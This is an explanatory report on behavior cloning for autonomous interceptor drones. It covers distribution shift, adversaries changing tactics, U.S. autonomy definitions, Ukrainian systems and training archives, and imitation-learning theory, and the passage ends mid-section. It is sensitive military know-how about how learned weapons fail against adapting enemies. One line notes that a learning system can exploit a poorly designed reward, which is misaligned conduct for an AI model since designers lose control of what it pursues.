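# Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Weapons When Adversaries Change Tactics

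## Behavior cloning, autonomous weapons and drift

Behavior cloning is a machine learning method in which a computer learns to act by copying the recorded actions of an expert, usually a person. An autonomous weapon can pick out and attack a target by itself once someone has switched it on. When engineers combine the two, they use recordings of human operators to teach a weapon to find, follow or intercept its targets. These recordings show how an enemy behaved in the past, but enemies change their equipment and tactics, often because of the very weapon they face. How badly and how fast the learned behavior then degrades matters to the people who supervise these weapons and to those who write the rules for fielding them.

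An interceptor drone is a small, cheap drone that destroys another drone in flight. Suppose an air-defense unit has recorded skilled pilots steering interceptors into intruding drones over a summer. Most of the intruders flew straight and level toward their targets, and a few weaved. Engineers train a neural network on the recordings and install it in the interceptor, which can now chase intruders without a pilot.

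### Learning from demonstrations

The network in the interceptor is a *policy*, a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. Its inputs might be the intruder's position in the camera image, the rate at which that image grows, and the interceptor's own speed. Its output is a steering command. For training, the recorded flights, called *demonstrations*, are treated as a long list of situations, each paired with the action the pilot took. Behavior cloning fits the policy to that list by supervised learning, which is also used to train programs to label photographs. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) presents behavior cloning as the standard form of imitation learning and notes that the expert, here the pilot, may also be an existing control program or a mixture of several experts.

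The training objective fits on one line:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(s_i),\, a_i\big)$$

Here $s_i$ is a recorded situation, $a_i$ is what the expert did in it, and $N$ is the number of recorded pairs. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is a network with adjustable weights $\theta$, and the loss $\ell$ measures the mismatch between the policy's action and the expert's. Training repeatedly computes the policy's actions for some recorded situations, compares them with the expert's, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference.

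The survey *Physical AI* (2026) explains that when demonstrations disagree, a squared-error loss pulls the policy toward the mean of the recorded actions, and an absolute-error loss pulls it toward the median. If half the pilots passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy trained on squared error may steer down the middle, even though no pilot did so. Other methods avoid this by learning a probability for each possible action. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (2023) gives this form of the objective, which is to maximize the probability that the policy assigns to the expert's recorded actions.

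Whichever loss the engineers choose, the average runs over the situations that the expert visited. Writing $d_E$ for the distribution of those situations and $\pi_E$ for the expert's own policy, the quantity that training tries to make small is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_E}\big[\ell(\pi_\theta(s),\, \pi_E(s))\big].$$

The formula has no term for hitting the intruder. Instead, the method assumes, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, that the expert acts optimally and that the demonstrations are enough to infer the right action in any situation. The formula also weights each situation by how often it came up. Weaving intruders were rare in the example, so a policy that handles them poorly can still have a very low average error. That error also doesn't measure how the policy handles maneuvers the pilots never met.

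An engineer wants a small mismatch in the situations that the policy itself will encounter. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell stated this goal in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) and noted that it is hard to achieve because those situations depend on the policy. A small steering error puts the interceptor in a position the pilots were rarely in, where the next error may be larger. In a chase, the other aircraft also affects these situations, since every turn it makes changes what the interceptor's camera shows. Any difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it encounters in use is a *distribution shift*. Gammelli and colleagues treat it as a typical hazard of imitation learning, even for robots without an adversary.

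### Other ways to guide an interceptor

Reinforcement learning doesn't need an expert to demonstrate the task. Engineers write a reward, a numerical score for outcomes, and the policy improves by trial and error, usually in a simulator. In *Reinforcement Learning based Air Combat Maneuver Generation*, Özbek and Koyuncu (2022) trained a simulated drone to reach a fixed point on a square map four kilometers wide. The drone gained 10,000 points for arriving, lost 100 for hitting a wall, and lost a tiny amount at every step in proportion to its remaining distance. For the first 200 practice runs, it moved at random to gather experience.

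Gammelli and colleagues warn that a good reward for training a policy is hard to design, that a learning system can exploit a poor one in ways the designer did not want, and that exploration in the real world can be expensive or unsafe. A unit that already has a summer of good recordings therefore has an obvious reason to clone its pilots instead. A policy trained by reward may find moves that no pilot used, but only against the opponents its designers put into the simulator.

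A third option involves no learning. Proportional navigation, the classic guidance law for homing missiles, turns the interceptor at a rate proportional to how fast its line of sight to the target rotates. If that line stops rotating while the distance shrinks, the two aircraft are on a collision course, so the interceptor steers to cancel the rotation. The engineer who wrote the rule can state its assumptions, such as how sharply the interceptor must be able to turn. An enemy can still beat it, but the defender has a fair chance of working out which assumption failed. A cloned policy also depends on assumptions, but they are implicit in the recordings and the network's weights.

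Learned perception differs from behavior cloning, but the two are easy to confuse because both train neural networks on recorded material. A perception model learns from labeled footage to detect or track objects. It outputs a box around a drone in an image, and a separate component does the steering. Gammelli and colleagues describe an ordinary quadrotor in which an object detector handles about 30 camera frames a second, while a planner updates the intended path about 10 times a second and a flight controller adjusts the motors about 200 times a second. An interceptor could combine a learned detector with proportional navigation without copying any operator's flying.

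Different enemy changes affect the detector and the cloned steering. A new shape or paint scheme may cause the detector to miss a real target (a *false negative*) or treat a non-target as a target (a *false positive*). A new turning pattern may defeat the cloned steering without affecting the detector. The two are not always separate, since some recent robots use a single network for everything from camera image to motor command, as Gammelli and colleagues also note. Marketing makes the distinction harder to see, because defense contractors will often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

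### Who decides to attack

Whether a weapon is autonomous doesn't depend on how its software was developed. The most widely cited definitions are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the American military. Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further operator input. A semi-autonomous system engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It can still track, prioritize and home in on those targets by itself.

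By this test, a weapon can be autonomous without any machine learning. According to Just Security, the Israeli Harpy, a decades-old drone that seeks out and destroys radar transmitters, arguably qualifies. A weapon that learned to steer through behavior cloning can also be only semi-autonomous. If the operator marks an intruder on a screen and the network flies only the last stretch, the network provides *terminal guidance*, which is software that steers a weapon to a selected target without the operator's control link.

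The directive's autonomous class includes operator-supervised systems, which select and attack targets by themselves but let an operator stop an engagement. Academic writers distinguish a human "in the loop," who must approve each attack, from a human "on the loop," who can only intervene. Just Security matches the first roughly to the semi-autonomous category and the second to the operator-supervised one. If the operator does nothing, an interceptor with a human in the loop holds off, while one with a human on the loop attacks. An operator on the loop who fails to notice that the software has mistaken a friendly drone for an intruder therefore lets the attack proceed. The same mistake leads to an attack with a human in the loop only if the operator approves the target, which an inattentive operator may do.

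The same weapon can often run with an operator either in the loop or on the loop. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but an operator must still make the final decision on each attack, according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive cited by Just Security. American policy does not require this. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) lists the supposed requirement for a human in the loop among the myths about the Pentagon's directive, whose actual standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive may soon change, since a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). This report uses the definitions in the 2023 version.

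### Random, gradual and adversarial change

Chases vary randomly as gusts push the interceptor, the camera shakes, and intruders fly at slightly different heights. If a policy is trained on enough flights, its data includes plenty of this variation. Some interceptors will miss, but the mix of situations stays the same, so next month's miss rate should be similar to the rate in last month's tests.

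*Concept drift* is a change over time in the data that a deployed model faces, or in what those data mean. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) lists seasonal changes, shifting demand and aging sensors as ordinary causes. The interceptor's pilots made their recordings in summer. By November the cloud is low, the light is poor and grit has scratched the lens, and the interceptor gradually misses more often. These conditions do not change in response to what the interceptor does, so the drift is comparatively easy to treat. The unit records autumn flights and retrains the policy.

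Now suppose that the people who send the intruders study their losses, work out that the interceptors handle a straight course well, and program their drones to turn. *Tactical drift* is drift caused by an adversary who changes equipment or tactics. The closest concept in the machine-learning literature is adversarial drift, which Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) describe in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* for classifiers, programs that sort items such as messages into legitimate and malicious. They say that only the malicious items change, that the change depends on the classifier in use because the attacker studies it first, and that the aim is always to defeat that classifier.

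Of the three features, dependence on the deployed model applies best to weapons and causes the most trouble. If the enemy's next move depends on the policy currently deployed, old recordings cannot show what it will be, and a new policy gives the enemy something new to study. The other two features fit war more loosely. An enemy may fit a faster engine to get past anti-aircraft guns and accidentally disrupt the interceptor. Friendly aircraft also change, which changes the set of things the interceptor must leave alone.

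The two settings also differ in what the attacker can observe. Sethi and Kantardzic's attacker submits crafted samples to the classifier, as any customer could, and sees the response. An enemy air force has to send aircraft, and often learns only that one did not arrive, not whether an interceptor, a gun or an engine failure brought it down. This should slow the enemy's learning, but how much cannot be estimated from the classifier research.

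Tactical drift also differs from data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. An enemy who programs a turn doesn't need to tamper with the defender's data. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) similarly distinguishes between noise, genuine drift and adversarial drift, but the adversary it considers poisons the data.

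The U.S. Department of Defense's definition of a weapon "failure" includes jamming, decoys, other enemy countermeasures and unanticipated situations on the battlefield, as well as malfunctions and coding errors. How long a failure caused by new enemy tactics lasts depends largely on the *retraining cycle*, the time from the enemy's change to a tested, updated model in use. For the interceptor, that means noticing the extra misses, tracing them to the turns rather than to the November cloud, recording pilots against turning intruders, training and testing a new policy, and loading it onto every aircraft. If the enemy finds each new maneuver in less time than that, the interceptor always flies with a policy trained for an earlier one.

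### Why the evidence is indirect

Measuring this directly would require logging the monthly results of a fielded weapon with a cloned policy and marking the dates when the enemy changed tactics. No such public study has turned up. Militaries have good reason to keep these figures secret, since they would show an enemy where the weapon fails. The Pentagon does not even discuss which weapons go through its review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to share information on specific systems, and in June 2026 DefenseScoop still found the department "largely unforthcoming."

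Open files would settle less than one might hope, because a peacetime test measures the weapon only against the opponents that the testers thought of. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists gaps between performance in exercises and in combat among the risks of AI-based weapons. It also describes brittleness, an often rapid decline in performance when conditions differ from those in a model's training data, sometimes in ways that a person would consider irrelevant.

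That leaves several partial substitutes. Theory can establish what an adapting opponent can do to a fixed policy under stated assumptions, but not how often real opponents manage it. Laboratory experiments provide exact numbers, but in games and simulators where a failed attack has no consequences for the attacker. Makers of malware detectors have years of dated records of real adversaries, but their programs classify files and don't steer anything. The war in Ukraine involves real weapons and enemies who adapt, but most figures come from the armies and manufacturers involved, and a drone that misses may have missed because of *electronic warfare* (the jamming or deception of radio links, navigation and sensors) rather than anything it learned. Studies of human operators help assess whether anyone would notice the failure, and legal and policy texts cover what a military must do once someone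 has noticed.

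## What fielded weapons are known to learn from human operators

The weapons with the best public documentation are Ukrainian, and they mostly use recordings to learn to recognize targets. Company statements, ministry announcements and press reports describe many detectors and trackers trained on combat footage, but none of these sources establishes that a weapon in use steers, or decides to attack, by copying pilots' recorded actions.

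Behavior cloning learns from situations paired with the operator's actions, but a video of a chase supplies only the situations. It shows the target growing in the picture, while the pilot's stick movements are recorded in a separate log, if at all. Engineers can estimate the missing commands from how the picture shifts between frames, though this adds some error, so cloning is still possible from video alone. A perception model needs labels rather than commands, so the annotations that developers pay for are a fair clue to what they are training.

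### SkyFall's P1-SUN

The Shahed is an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone that Russia now builds itself and launches at Ukrainian cities in large numbers. The Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall makes the P1-SUN interceptor to counter it and has added an AI module to the newest version. *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (Low, 2026) reposts a June 2026 New York Times report by Maria Varenikova that describes a test of that version. The software detected a replica Shahed long before the pilot could have and marked it with a green square on his screen. The pilot flew the interceptor toward it by hand until its shape was clear, ordered the software to follow it, and let go of the controls. Once the interceptor had steered itself close enough, he pressed a button for the final attack.

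SkyFall trained this system on more than 10,000 videos of Shahed interceptions, Varenikova reports. The videos seem to have taught it to recognize Shaheds rather than to fly. According to Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defense technology hub, dozens of companies use the videos to train systems for recognizing Shaheds. SOFX's *SkyFall unveils AI interceptor that hunts Shaheds without GPUs* says the training produced a "machine vision model" and that SkyFall also used synthetic data imitating the signatures of enemy drones. *Ukraine Unveils AI-Powered P1-SUN Long Drone That Spots Shaheds Faster* (Khomenko, 2026) reports that the company mentioned another source at a Paris defense exhibition, a platform that reproduces the Shahed's heat signature. An imitation heat signature mainly helps a detector that has to work at night.

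SkyFall told Khomenko's outlet that it continually uses flight footage and telemetry, the stream of measurements a drone sends back, to improve navigation, recognition and targeting. Telemetry can include the pilot's commands, so it could supply the actions that video lacks for behavior cloning. Engineers could also use it to tune a conventional autopilot, and the statement doesn't specify a method.

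The many accounts of this training come from little more than one source. The trade site DroneXL took the figure of 10,000 videos from the Times, as did RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine unveils long-range AI interceptor drone, NYT reports* (2026), and the exhibition coverage repeats what SkyFall told visitors. The Times adds its own reporting on how the pilot and software divide the work, which its reporter could watch. But RBC-Ukraine writes that an operator can control dozens of missions at once, whereas in Varenikova's Times report one pilot handles one mission at a time and may eventually oversee several.

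### MaXon and the 95 percent figure

The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Next-generation interceptors* describes a second interceptor and reports that its developer, a participant in Brave1, has automated 95% of the interception cycle, from launching the drone to destroying a Shahed. The company is MaXon Systems, a Kyiv start-up. In the ministry's account, the operator follows incoming targets, selects one and gives the command to engage, after which the system guides the drone, identifies the Shahed and attacks it.

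The ministry doesn't explain what the 95% is a percentage of. Defence Blog's *Ukraine's autonomous Shahed killer costs $3,500 per unit* (2026), which relays an interview that MaXon's chief executive, Oleksiy Solntsev, gave to Defender Media, describes "90 to 95 percent autonomous interceptions," with pilots making minor corrections. That could mean a share of the interceptions or a share of the work in each one. Neither is a hit rate, and neither indicates how much of the software came from training data.

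In Solntsev's description of the flight, the interceptor launches at the press of a button, climbs to a preset altitude and waits. The operator picks a target on a display of radar data and presses Start. MaXon's autopilot then flies the drone toward the target, navigating by beacons and onboard sensors instead of GPS. All of this is ordinary guidance. On the final approach, AI software from a Dutch partner detects the Shahed, tracks it and steers the interceptor into it. The detection is probably learned. The steering could follow a fixed law or a trained network, and the public accounts fit both.

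The operator can cancel the attack at any moment, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian AI Interceptors Are Now Downing Russian Shahed Drones Autonomously*. The interceptor pursues only the target that a person selected, so it is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions, no matter how much of the flight it automates. The P1-SUN was also semi-autonomous when the Times saw it fly, although SkyFall is testing a version that would launch automatically when radar detects an attack.

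Terminal guidance may need hardly any learning. Fiducial, a start-up from Delft, sells interceptor software built on classical computer vision and geometry, whose behavior an engineer can reason through. The company adds AI only where it clearly does better, and the scarcity of training data for unusual cases makes that caution especially relevant in defense, according to Roos (2026), in *Delft startup Fiducial raises €2M for drone autonomy without GPS or radar*. razomua.media's *Drone Without a Pilot* goes further and reports that the guidance system Fiducial tested on a Ukrainian interceptor has no neural networks. Its chief executive, Andreas Verbruggen, argues there that nothing needs retraining if an enemy drone changes shape or speed. (Solntsev did not name MaXon's Dutch partner, and a shared nationality is no evidence that it is Fiducial.)

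Verbruggen's argument is sound about retraining, because a program without trained weights has none to update. But the program may still stop working. Hand-written vision code also contains assumptions about how a target stands out against the sky, and software can't compensate for an interceptor that is too slow. MaXon is planning upgrades to counter jet-powered Shaheds because they demand more performance from the interceptor itself.

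### Strike drones and fighter jets

The most detailed public account of Ukrainian guidance software is Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. It draws on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officers and runs to the end of 2024, when AI on Ukrainian drones was limited to basic object recognition and tracking.

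In two case studies by Bondar, the learning she describes concerns what the target looks like. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a $50 to $100 module for first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies through a live camera feed. The pilot finds a truck in the picture and flips a switch. One algorithm then tracks the truck, another controls the drone's flight, and a neural network keeps refining the outline of the target. Another company, ZIR System, makes a kit with a model trained on open-source data to identify infantry, cars, artillery and tanks. The kit uses ArduPilot, a free autopilot program, for autonomous flight.

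In a more general passage, the CSIS study describes autonomous navigation as using machine learning instead of fixed rules, and elsewhere it mentions reinforcement learning in some recognition systems. If fielded drones do learn to navigate, that would be a form of learned control, but it would be behavior cloning only if the training examples came from pilots.

Air combat is a natural place to look for cloned pilots because fighter pilots are expensive experts and air forces record their flights in detail. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) describes tests by the U.S. Air Force and Lockheed Martin in which AI agents flew the X-62, a modified F-16, through 27 intercepts of airborne targets over eight flights, using data from an infrared sensor pod. The completed intercepts don't show whether the agents learned from recorded pilots or from a reward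 in a simulator. The X-62 is also a test aircraft, so even a cloned agent on board would not be a fielded weapon.

Some developers hope to go beyond target recognition. OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had collected two million hours of footage by December 2024. The Express Tribune (2024) reported that the footage was expected to improve combat tactics as well as target identification. A model of tactics would have to learn something about what crews decided, so that use of the data comes closer to cloning than anything in the ministry's announcements, although it is only a possible use and not a weapon.

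### What the footage archives contain

On March 12, 2026, Ukraine's defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, opened the country's battlefield data to domestic companies and allies for training AI models. According to the ministry's statement, reported in Hubina's (2026) *Ukraine grants partners access to battlefield data for AI training*, the data include "millions of annotated frames" from tens of thousands of combat flights. Developers already use them to train networks that identify ground and air targets in Delta, the military's battle-management system. The annotations mark objects such as vehicles, drones and infantry, which makes the frames material for learned perception. CEPA's *Ukraine's World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business* describes how a company building a Shahed interceptor would take thousands of examples of Shaheds from the archive and leave out the tanks.

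Published sizes of the archive vary because they measure different things. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* reports five million frames on the ministry's training platform, while *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) reports more than two million hours of video. At 30 frames per second, five million frames would fill about 46 hours, and two million hours would contain more than 200 billion frames. Annotators presumably take a few frames from each of many flights, so the labeled set is more varied than 46 hours of continuous video would be. If both figures describe the same archive, people have labeled only a tiny fraction of it.

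The archive includes footage of strikes, surveillance and targets taking evasive action, according to DroneXL, which relays reporting by Andrew Kramer in The New York Times. Companies can train models on the videos but cannot take them away. They could use the evasion footage to train a model that predicts what a target will do next, rather than one that recognizes objects or copies pilots. Bondar expects future guidance systems to anticipate maneuvers by learning from large datasets of vehicle and human movement. Such a model would learn from the enemy's behavior, so it would lose accuracy whenever the enemy found a new way to dodge.

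The American company Enabled Intelligence offers a separate collection of more than 500,000 hours of labeled drone footage from the war. The labels cover object detection, vehicle classification and activity on the ground, according to UNITED24 Media's *500,000 Hours of Ukraine Combat Footage Are Now Training the Next Generation*, which relies on DefenseScoop's *Data from half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage* (2026). This collection, too, is for training perception. A buyer who wanted to use it to clone the pilots' control of the drones would have to reconstruct their commands.

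### What gets into an archive

Combat footage is a biased sample of combat. The 10,000 videos behind the P1-SUN show interceptions, so they come from chases in which a pilot found and reached the Shahed, and they leave out any Shahed that nobody spotted. In ground combat, a strike drone that loses its video link to jamming usually sends back nothing about its last seconds, and any onboard recording is lost with the aircraft.

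The effect of this selection is easy to calculate. Let $p(x)$ be the share of enemy drones that behave in way $x$, and $r(x)$ the chance that an encounter with such a drone ends up in the archive. The share of the archive showing behavior $x$ is then

$$p_{\text{archive}}(x)=\frac{p(x)\,r(x)}{\sum_{x'}p(x')\,r(x')}.$$

If a unit keeps only videos of successful interceptions, the better a new enemy tactic works, the fewer examples of it the archive will contain. In an invented example, 80 of 100 intruders fly straight and 20 weave, and pilots catch 60% of the straight fliers and 15% of the weavers. The archive gains 48 straight flights and 3 weaving ones, so weavers are 20% of the intruders but only 6% of the footage. If the enemy notices that weaving works and half of all intruders begin to weave, the share of weavers in new footage rises only to 20%.

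Keeping failed chases in the training data would help a detector a good deal, because annotators can still draw a box around a Shahed that got away. For behavior cloning the choice is harder. A failed chase shows a difficult situation together with actions that didn't work, and a policy trained to copy those actions may learn to fail. Leaving such flights out removes the bad demonstrations, but also the situations in which the policy most needs guidance.

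Engagement decisions would be the hardest to learn from existing footage. A policy that copied operators' decisions to attack would also need recordings of operators who looked at a possible target and held back. Strike videos show only attacks. Surveillance footage shows many people and vehicles that no one attacked, but usually without a record of whether an operator decided against attacking or had no weapon within reach.

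Archives also overrepresent whatever the enemy was using when the footage was recorded. Old footage stays in the collection after the enemy has repainted, rebuilt or replaced the equipment in it. New footage corrects this only if someone labels it, which is slow. In Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026), a drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Walrus" says that labeling and cleaning data, along with training the model, is always the most expensive and time-consuming part. In Walrus's experience, the quality of the data and labels matters far more than that of the model.

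### Why footage from one drone may not suit another

Peter Kant, chief executive of Enabled Intelligence, told DefenseScoop that with his company's data different types of drones "can quickly be AI-enabled," but the history of the Ukrainian ministry's own models suggests that this depends on the drone. In 2022, while Russian columns were moving along Ukrainian highways, a volunteer team that later became part of the Delta project trained models on footage from stationary roadside cameras. Russian forces then retreated from northern Ukraine, and in most areas their equipment stopped moving freely along the roads. CSIS reports that the footage and the models trained on it became less useful. The fighting had moved to where the training data did not apply, although the Russians had not set out to defeat the cameras.

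The team, known as Avengers, turned to drone footage and found that perspective, resolution and the size of objects varied from one video to the next. A truck that appears large and side-on in roadside footage is only a few pixels seen from the top in video from a high reconnaissance drone, and each doubling of the distance halves its width in the picture. In infrared video, its appearance also depends on whether the engine has been running, because a warm engine shows up bright. A National Guard developer called "Jack" made the same point about interceptors, telling Euromaidan Press that detecting a Shahed at long range and tracking a quadcopter at 200 meters are different problems that each need their own training and evaluation.

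Avengers responded by training several small models, each for one source, such as a type of drone or satellite imagery, because these proved much more accurate than a single large model. A manufacturer can now ask for footage that matches its product's flight altitude, camera type and resolution. The team also keeps a set of test images that does not overlap with the training data. For a given Russian tank, that set includes images of it in other paint colors, under camouflage, in bushes or behind an anti-drone net. This is a sensible check, but it can include only disguises that someone has already photographed or thought of.

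Kant may still be right about a first version. A developer can train a general model on half a million hours of varied data and then adjust it with a smaller, matched set, which should take less time than starting from scratch. But each matching requirement shrinks the pool of data. A manufacturer that asks for data from one camera, at one altitude, in winter, against a drone the enemy introduced last month may find very little.

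### Which arguments about cloning still apply

If these weapons mostly learn to detect objects, some of the worries about behavior cloning apply to them in full and others hardly at all. Replacing the pilot's action in the cloning objective with a labeled box gives a standard objective for training a detector, so a detector shares the cloned policy's weakness in rare or unrecorded situations.

Pilots also influence a detector even when no system is trained to copy their flying. They choose the direction of approach, the distance at which they turn toward the target, and the weather they fly in, and the detector trains on the resulting footage. An autopilot may approach differently. MaXon's operator can select the method and speed of the approach, and some choices could bring the camera to angles that are rare in footage from hand-flown interceptors. The autopilot's flying would then cause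 a distribution shift even if the enemy had changed nothing.

Small steering errors that build up are less of a concern when a detector feeds a fixed guidance law. A poorly placed bounding box can turn the interceptor the wrong way and worsen the camera's view, but the guidance law can correct the course after the next good detection. A cloned policy may be unable to do this if the pilots it learned from never had to recover from that position. The detector's more serious failure is to lose the target or lock onto something else.

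An enemy who has watched enough human pilots might predict how an interceptor with a cloned policy will respond to a turn. Knowing pilots' habits helps much less against an interceptor that combines learned perception with a conventional guidance law. The enemy then has to change what the sensor picks up or outfly the interceptor.

The repair depends on which part failed. If the model fails because targets look different, it needs new labeled examples. CSIS reports that the team behind Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognizes aircraft by their sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone to train its model, and then updates every station remotely. An interceptor maker may wait longer for its data, because an interceptor's camera has to get close to a drone, while a microphone records any drone that flies past.

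## Why a faithful copy of an expert can still be exploited, in theory

New footage fixes a learned model only if it shows the situations in which the model fails. Theorists have identified these situations for cloned policies, first for a policy acting alone and more recently for one facing an opponent who picks moves to defeat it. No fielded weapon is publicly known to use a cloned policy, but learned detectors are also prone to fail in situations missing from their training data.

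### How small errors add up

Suppose the cloned interceptor makes $T$ steering decisions in a chase, and each decision receives a penalty between 0 and 1. In the situations the pilots recorded, it chooses a different action from theirs with probability $\varepsilon$. If every error affected only its own step, its total penalty would exceed the pilots' by at most $T\varepsilon$ on average. But one bad turn can take the interceptor outside the recorded situations, and in the worst case it then keeps making errors until the chase ends.

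Ross and Bagnell turned this argument into a bound in 2010. The first error can come at any of the $T$ steps, with a probability of about $\varepsilon$ at each, and it can then cost up to 1 at every remaining step, of which there are at most $T$. Writing $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of a policy and $\pi_E$ for the expert's policy, this gives

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

A chase twice as long can therefore lead to four times as many errors. Errors do grow this fast in some problems. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell cite an example in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before it, so an error carries forward. With an error rate of 0.1% on correct inputs and a sequence of 100 items, their formula gives about 4.7 expected errors. If errors did not carry forward,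 the expected number would be 0.1.

They also found the effect in two video games. In one, a simple controller learned to steer a kart around a track floating in space by copying a person's laps. Training it on more laps did not reduce its falls, because the laps were nearly identical and never showed how to get back from the edge. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The copy often ended up right against an obstacle, where the expert had never been, and got stuck.

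Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Engineers let an ordinary cloned policy act, record the situations it gets into, and ask the expert for the right action in each one. They add the answers to the training data, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat. For the interceptor, the network would fly practice chases and pilots would mark what they would have done at each moment, including in awkward positions they would never have got into themselves. In the kart game, each round added about one lap of data, and after 15 rounds the controller no longer fell off the track.

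With enough rounds, DAgger finds a policy $\hat\pi$ for which

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + O(1).$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best available policy on the situations collected over $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is a term that doesn't grow with $T$. The factor $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can worsen the result if the expert takes over immediately afterward. If a pilot could quickly recover from the copy's bad turn, $u$ is small, and the copy's shortfall relative to the expert grows only in proportion to the length of the chase. If one bad turn lets a fast intruder get away for good, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than the one for plain cloning.

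### A less pessimistic bound and a more pessimistic one

The quadratic bound was long a main argument for querying the expert. Plain cloning can do better than that bound suggests if engineers choose the right training loss, as Foster, Block and Misra showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). They use the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalizes a policy for giving a low probability to the action that the expert took. With $n$ recorded flights, a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies and an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the copy's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

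$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. $R$ is the largest total reward available in one flight. The number of steps does not appear. An interceptor that scores 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss has $R=1$, so a longer chase doesn't require more demonstrations. If it earns a reward at every step, $R$ grows in proportion to the length of the chase, and so does the bound.

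The proof works by counting flights that contain an error instead of individual errors. The copy and the expert face the same situations until the copy first makes a different choice. The chance that the copy departs from the expert's choice during its own flight therefore equals the chance that the two disagree somewhere in the expert's flight, which engineers can estimate from the recordings. This does not contradict Ross and Bagnell, because they take the error rate per step as given, whereas Foster and colleagues ask how many demonstrations the copy needs.

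The result holds only if the candidate policies include the expert's own and the same network handles every step, since a separate policy for each step brings the quadratic growth back. Human pilots also vary in what they do. For experts who act partly at random, the guaranteed error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ rather than $1/n$, and if rewards accumulate at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length of the task.

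Flight control adds a difficulty because steering is continuous. The argument about first departures requires the copy to choose exactly the expert's action most of the time. A network that chooses between "left" and "right" can do that, but one that outputs an angle is almost always off by a fraction of a degree. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed control problems in which small disturbances die out by themselves, yet the error of any smooth, deterministic copy grows exponentially with the number of steps. For example, two aircraft might handle differently, each with its own pilot, and the recordings might be too scarce to reveal which aircraft a copy will fly. No copy could then both imitate the recordings closely and keep both aircraft stable.

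In a simulation of such a problem, a standard cloned policy did worse than issuing no commands at all. Policies that commit to several actions at a time, as is common in robotics, did better. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain cloning works if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's usual path and the expert's own steering keeps the system stable. Error does not always grow exponentially in practice. Foster and colleagues found that task length made no difference for a simulated walking robot, which also has continuous controls.

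All of these results assume that the world responds to the copy as it responded to the expert. Under that assumption, the copy gets into unfamiliar situations only through its own errors, so a perfect copy would never get into any. An opponent who changes tactics can put even a perfect copy in unfamiliar situations.

### Value gap and Nash gap

Theorists model contests, such as one between an interceptor and an intruder, as Markov games. At each step both players observe the state and act, and the next state depends on both actions. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Let $\mu$ be the interceptor's policy, $\nu$ the intruder's, and $V^{\mu,\nu}$ the interceptor's expected total reward. The experts who produced the recordings play $\mu_E$ and $\nu_E$, and the copies learned from those recordings are $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\nu$.

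The *value gap* is what the players lose if everybody follows the learned policies instead of the experts'. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, define it as the loss of whichever player loses most:

$$\text{ValueGap}(\pi)=\max_i\big(V_i^{\pi_E}-V_i^{\pi}\big),$$

where $\pi$ collects the learned policies of all the players and $V_i$ is the expected reward of player $i$. This extends the usual yardstick for a single learner, and it assumes that nobody changes policy after the copy takes over.

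The *Nash gap* measures what the players could gain by changing. For two players in a zero-sum game, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, define it as

$$\text{NashGap}(\mu,\nu)=\max_{\mu'}V^{\mu',\nu}-\min_{\nu'}V^{\mu,\nu'}.$$

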